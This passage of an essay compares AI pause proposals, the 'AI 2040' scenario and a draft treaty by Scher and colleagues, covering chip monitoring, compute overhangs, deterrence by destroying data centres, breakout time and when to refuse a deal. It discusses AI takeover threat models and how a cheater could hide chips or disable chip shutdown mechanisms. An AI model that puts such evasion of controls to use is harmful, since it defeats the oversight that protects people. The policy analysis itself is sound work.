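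3. They move those chips to data centres that the other country may audit, and install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe a system in which each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, without a world regulator. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

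The deal also limits automated AI research. Companies have to publish their methods, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Capabilities rise mainly because companies add chips, and they must not exceed a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment in sealed data centres, and people trust them with more only as the evidence improves.

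The last part of the deal is a threat that each country can destroy the other's computing power if the other breaks the deal, known in the scenario as "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". America builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each side's forces can reach the other's chips. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending encrypted messages authorising them to run.

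Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for fifty years. Arms agreements tend not to last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed much sooner. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could eventually reach superintelligence, though the AI Futures Project thinks it would need more than a decade. Better chips and methods will make hiding easier, and other dangers, such as nuclear war, will continue in the meantime.

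His choice of treaties makes agreements look a little too fragile. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it and built a bomb. An AI agreement might last as long, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

### A halt with no end date

Scher and colleagues would rather stop now, for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Their draft treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than DeepSeek-R1's training used. Smaller runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring. People may keep using existing models.

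The draft treaty would require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is this low because the number of chips a secret project needs doesn't depend on how many the rest of the world has. *AI 2040* relies more on the largest data centres being easy to find.

The biggest difference is that the draft treaty bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the legal limit in a little over four years. A single discovery can also save years, as the transformer did by cutting the computing power needed about sevenfold. If such progress continued, inspectors would eventually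 have to monitor ordinary computers.

Safety researchers would have much weaker AI help during a long halt of this kind than under *AI 2040*. Scher and colleagues accept this because they doubt anyone could trust the stronger AIs. They grant that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

Events may have weakened their plan. They wrote in November 2025 that the world has to stop before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as ban new training. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that the world was close to this point a year later, if not already past it. A version of the treaty signed in 2027 would probably need strict rules on using AI for research.

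### What inspectors can't see

Both plans work best on large data centres, which use so much electricity that a country can hardly hide them. The plans work less well against a small hidden stock of chips.

If a country hides 1.5% of today's chips and its methods become three times as efficient each year, in less than four years those chips could do as much as all of today's chips do with today's methods. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends heavily on slow progress in methods, though the country wouldn't necessarily have superintelligence after those four years. In *AI 2040*, companies publish their methods, so the hidden project would get many of them without having to develop them.

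Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how serious this is. One expects researchers to find and publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He would restrict what researchers may tell each other and let Chinese and American officials sit in each other's labs. Another replied that about 90% of progress in methods helps only developers with a lot of computing power. If so, the hidden project would gain much less than the calculation suggests, but the remaining 10% could still include the kind of method the first commenter expects.

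A third commenter objected that the exchange of officials would let both governments learn of any breakthrough, which each could then run secretly. The deal would survive only if both feared misaligned AI so much that neither wanted to do this, which is much harder to achieve than an agreement on inspections.

Checking a ban on research is even harder, because a researcher can come up with a forbidden idea without using any chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, spies and protected whistleblowers, which they think is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that the treaty permits. They would catch a country that used its discoveries openly, but would find little evidence against one that saved them for later.

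### Who judges the evidence

When inspectors find something, someone still has to decide what it means. *AI 2040* leaves that decision to bargaining between the two presidents, as its critic complained.

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask an executive council for an on-site inspection. The council can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty allows a country to sabotage or bomb a project that is trying to build superintelligence.

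The council would be much better than leaving everything to the two presidents, but it would start with only two members, the United States and China. If one accused the other, they would probably disagree about the verdict too. A technical body could at least publish what the inspectors found, which would make it harder for the guilty country to win over everyone else.

Neither plan solves the separate problem of judging whether AI has become safe enough for development to continue. Test results rarely settle whether a model is aligned, so this judgement is less clear-cut than establishing whether a secret data centre exists.

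### Why a pause can end with a jump

If companies stop training frontier models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they build up an overhang, which they can use all at once when the pause ends.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year usable computing power doubles and better methods double what each chip can achieve. After two years, a company has four times the computing power and gets four times as much from it, so its next training run can be effectively 16 times as large as its last.

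| What continues during a two-year halt | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Methods only | None | 4 times | 4 times |
| Chips only | 4 times | None | 4 times |
| Neither | None | None | None |

Without a halt, the company would have reached the same point after two years, but through a series of models, and its staff and the public could have noticed problems in each one. The halt removes those intermediate models, but it also gives safety researchers two years to prepare, so a jump of this size isn't necessarily worse than steady progress. It is worse if their tests and safeguards only work on models slightly stronger than the ones they have studied.

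*AI 2040* creates a far larger overhang on purpose, because making AI more capable by adding chips is probably safer than doing so by inventing methods that nobody understands. Total computing power in its scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this buildup to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with firewood.

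The danger is an intelligence explosion after the deal breaks down. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use every method the consortium had banned, because companies had to publish them all.

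How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Davidson notes that if a takeover is almost certain anyway, a faster explosion can't make things much worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion and kept the risk at 10%, the deal could turn a moderate risk into a very large one.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy computing power would keep the overhang safe, as intended. The victim might take several days to detect the cheating, and the explosion could be over by then. The cheater could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its models elsewhere before the attack.

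He worries most that the victim wouldn't want to attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects an attack to bring retaliation. The same fear would discourage the victim from destroying the cheater's data centres, since the cheater would destroy the victim's in return. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by the late 2030s would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

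China would have another reason to hesitate before punishing American cheating. In the scenario, America has roughly twice as much computing power as China in 2040, but about ten times as many old chips in storage, where they are safe from attack. If China responded by destroying the chips outside storage, it would fall further behind.

Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, already fears that data centres built to be easy to destroy would tempt countries to strike first, or would be destroyed by mistake. Withholding the messages that keep the chips running would be a better first response, because the two countries could reverse it within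 hours. It would fail against a cheater who had disabled the mechanism, but discovering this would confirm that the alarm was real.

### Keeping the overhang small

The simplest remedy is to limit new chips during the pause. In the two-year example, this cuts the possible jump from 16-fold to 4-fold. Davidson leans towards a deal that bans new chips and chip factories at first and raises capabilities slowly through better methods. Governments could later allow more chips if that turned out to be safer. Allowing chips first and removing them later would be much harder, because people would have to demolish very expensive data centres.

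New methods have drawbacks: they may produce models whose reasoning nobody can read, and they are easier to steal than a building full of chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but his argument for keeping the choice open is good, especially for a short pause in which a few extra chips would add little to safety research.

One person who worked on *AI 2040* also prefers to restrict the supply of chips while letting research on methods continue. He thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many situations, but he doesn't show how he reached that figure. It would be far too high if methods kept improving threefold each year, so he must be assuming that a shortage of chips would slow that research too.

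Governments can also make companies restart in stages. In the example, effective computing power for training doubles every six months, so a two-year pause leaves a backlog of four doublings. A regulator could let the largest training run double every three months, with safety tests before each step. Catching up would then take two years, as long as the pause itself, because improving chips and methods would keep adding two doublings a year to the backlog.

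If the regulator allowed only the old pace of one doubling every six months, the backlog would never shrink. Any company that broke the rules could jump ahead by a factor of 16 at any time. A slow restart therefore needs strict enforcement throughout, or limits on chips that keep the backlog from building up.

### A ceiling based on breakout time

Breakout time is how long a cheater would need to get from what the rules allow to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond.

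A ceiling on AI could work the same way. Regulators would estimate how quickly a hidden project could reach a dangerous level if it started with the best permitted model, and set the ceiling low enough that this would take two or three years. The margin should be generous because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and because progress in AI speeds up further progress, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more.

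If a dangerous AI would take six doublings of effective computing power beyond the best permitted model, and a cheater could manage one every six months, the breakout time would be three years. If the cheater could use an overhang of four doublings, only two would remain, and the breakout time would fall to one year. The cheater could shorten this further by using the permitted model to help with the research.

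To get back to three years, regulators would have to remove the overhang or lower the ceiling by four doublings. Lowering the ceiling could mean switching off models that customers already use, or even deleting their weights. Companies would fight this, and lowering the ceiling can't undo the release of a model that anyone can download. It is much easier to set a cautious ceiling at the start and raise it later.

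A real hidden project would have fewer chips than a declared one, so its breakout time would be longer than in this example. But regulators would have to guess how many chips it had and which methods its staff knew, the two things inspectors are worst at finding out.

### Ending on a date or on evidence

A pause with a fixed end date is easier to agree to. Companies know how long they have to keep their staff, politicians can promise voters and investors that it will end, and nobody has to judge whether AI is safe. But a company that only has to wait has little reason to do good safety research. It can spend the time buying chips and planning the largest training run it can afford. When the pause ends, it can start that run whether or not anyone has learned to control the resulting model.

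Tying the end of a pause to evidence gives companies a reason to do the research that would produce it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions they propose once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the next systems. These conditions are sensible, but they don't include a required number of years or level of agreement.

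If the standard for ending a pause is vague, the pause could end too early or last too long. Companies that earn nothing until the pause ends will want to declare success early, and they produce most of the evidence on whether the standard has been met. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will be blamed, while few people will notice the cures or other benefits delayed by a refusal. Officials may therefore keep asking for one more test, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

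The rule for what happens when the parties can't agree matters as much as the standard itself. If a pause expires unless both countries renew it, either can end it by doing nothing. The draft treaty has no expiry date, and changes need the agreement of the whole executive council, so either country can keep the restrictions in place. An expiry date protects against a pause that never ends, while the treaty's approach protects against one that ends too soon. Since a takeover would be irreversible and delay usually isn't, it makes sense for the restrictions to continue when the parties disagree.

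The draft treaty lets a country leave after giving 12 months' notice. But the country would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A country determined to race would probably ignore those terms, while one with milder objections would have no reasonable way out and might refuse to sign.

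A combination would avoid many of these problems. The parties could schedule regular reviews instead of setting an end date, as the draft treaty does with its reviews every three years. At each review, the ceiling would rise by one small step if models had passed tests that the parties chose in advance, stay the same if the results were unclear, and fall if serious warning signs had appeared. Declaring success too early would then do less damage, because the ceiling would rise by only one small step. Officials might also find it easier to approve a small step than to end the pause. A national pause may last only a year, so officials might review it every two or three months.

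A country that pauses alone also has to end the pause before its lead runs out. If it leads by a year and wants three months for a careful restart, the pause can last only nine months. If it paused for the full year, it would have to restart in a hurry, with its rival caught up and an overhang ready to use.

### When to refuse a deal

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for being able to restrain AI development. If humanity can survive some dangers only by slowing down, a plan without that option amounts to accepting extinction in those cases. But Carlsmith also argues that an actual agreement may do so much harm that people should refuse it, even while a serious risk from misaligned AI remains.

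Carlsmith sees a reason for hope in the incentives of countries racing to build AI. He thinks their situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. It is often described instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The extinction risks in this table are from his example, but the values are invented.

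| Outcome | Risk of extinction | Value to our country if humanity survives | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our country builds superintelligence first | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The rival builds it first | 60% | 40 | 16 |
| Both go slowly | 10% | 70 | 63 |

If the rival goes slowly, our country should too, because going slowly is then worth 63 and racing is worth 50. If the rival races and our country has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 33 on average, while letting the rival win is worth 16. Each country therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do, so a country that assumes its rival will cheat may race and prompt the rival to race too.

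The same numbers can be used to decide when to refuse a deal. A race has an expected value of 33 and a 55% risk of extinction. A deal that cuts the risk to 10% is better than racing if the surviving world is worth more than about 37. Even a world run by the rival is worth more than that, so only a terrible deal would fail this test. If a badly enforced deal cut the risk only to 40%, the surviving world would have to be worth more than 55. Such a deal could easily fall short if it also put a few officials in permanent control of AI, and refusing it would then be reasonable even though a race would more likely than not end in extinction.

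Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power, since someone has to control the permitted projects and police everyone else. He also fears a political backlash, overhangs and giving ground to authoritarian governments. Davidson worries that the plan in *AI 2040* would bring China close to the United States in both chips and methods, leaving it much better placed to win if the deal then collapsed. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

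The argument can justify rejecting too many agreements, because any real agreement will look worse than an ideal one, and governments and companies that profit from racing will be quick to point out its faults. The fair comparison is between the agreement and the race that would follow a refusal. Carlsmith himself wants people to try hard to make restraint possible, and thinks even limited or temporary success could help a great deal. A government that turns down one deal can still register its chips, develop monitoring equipment and tell the other side which changes would persuade it to sign.
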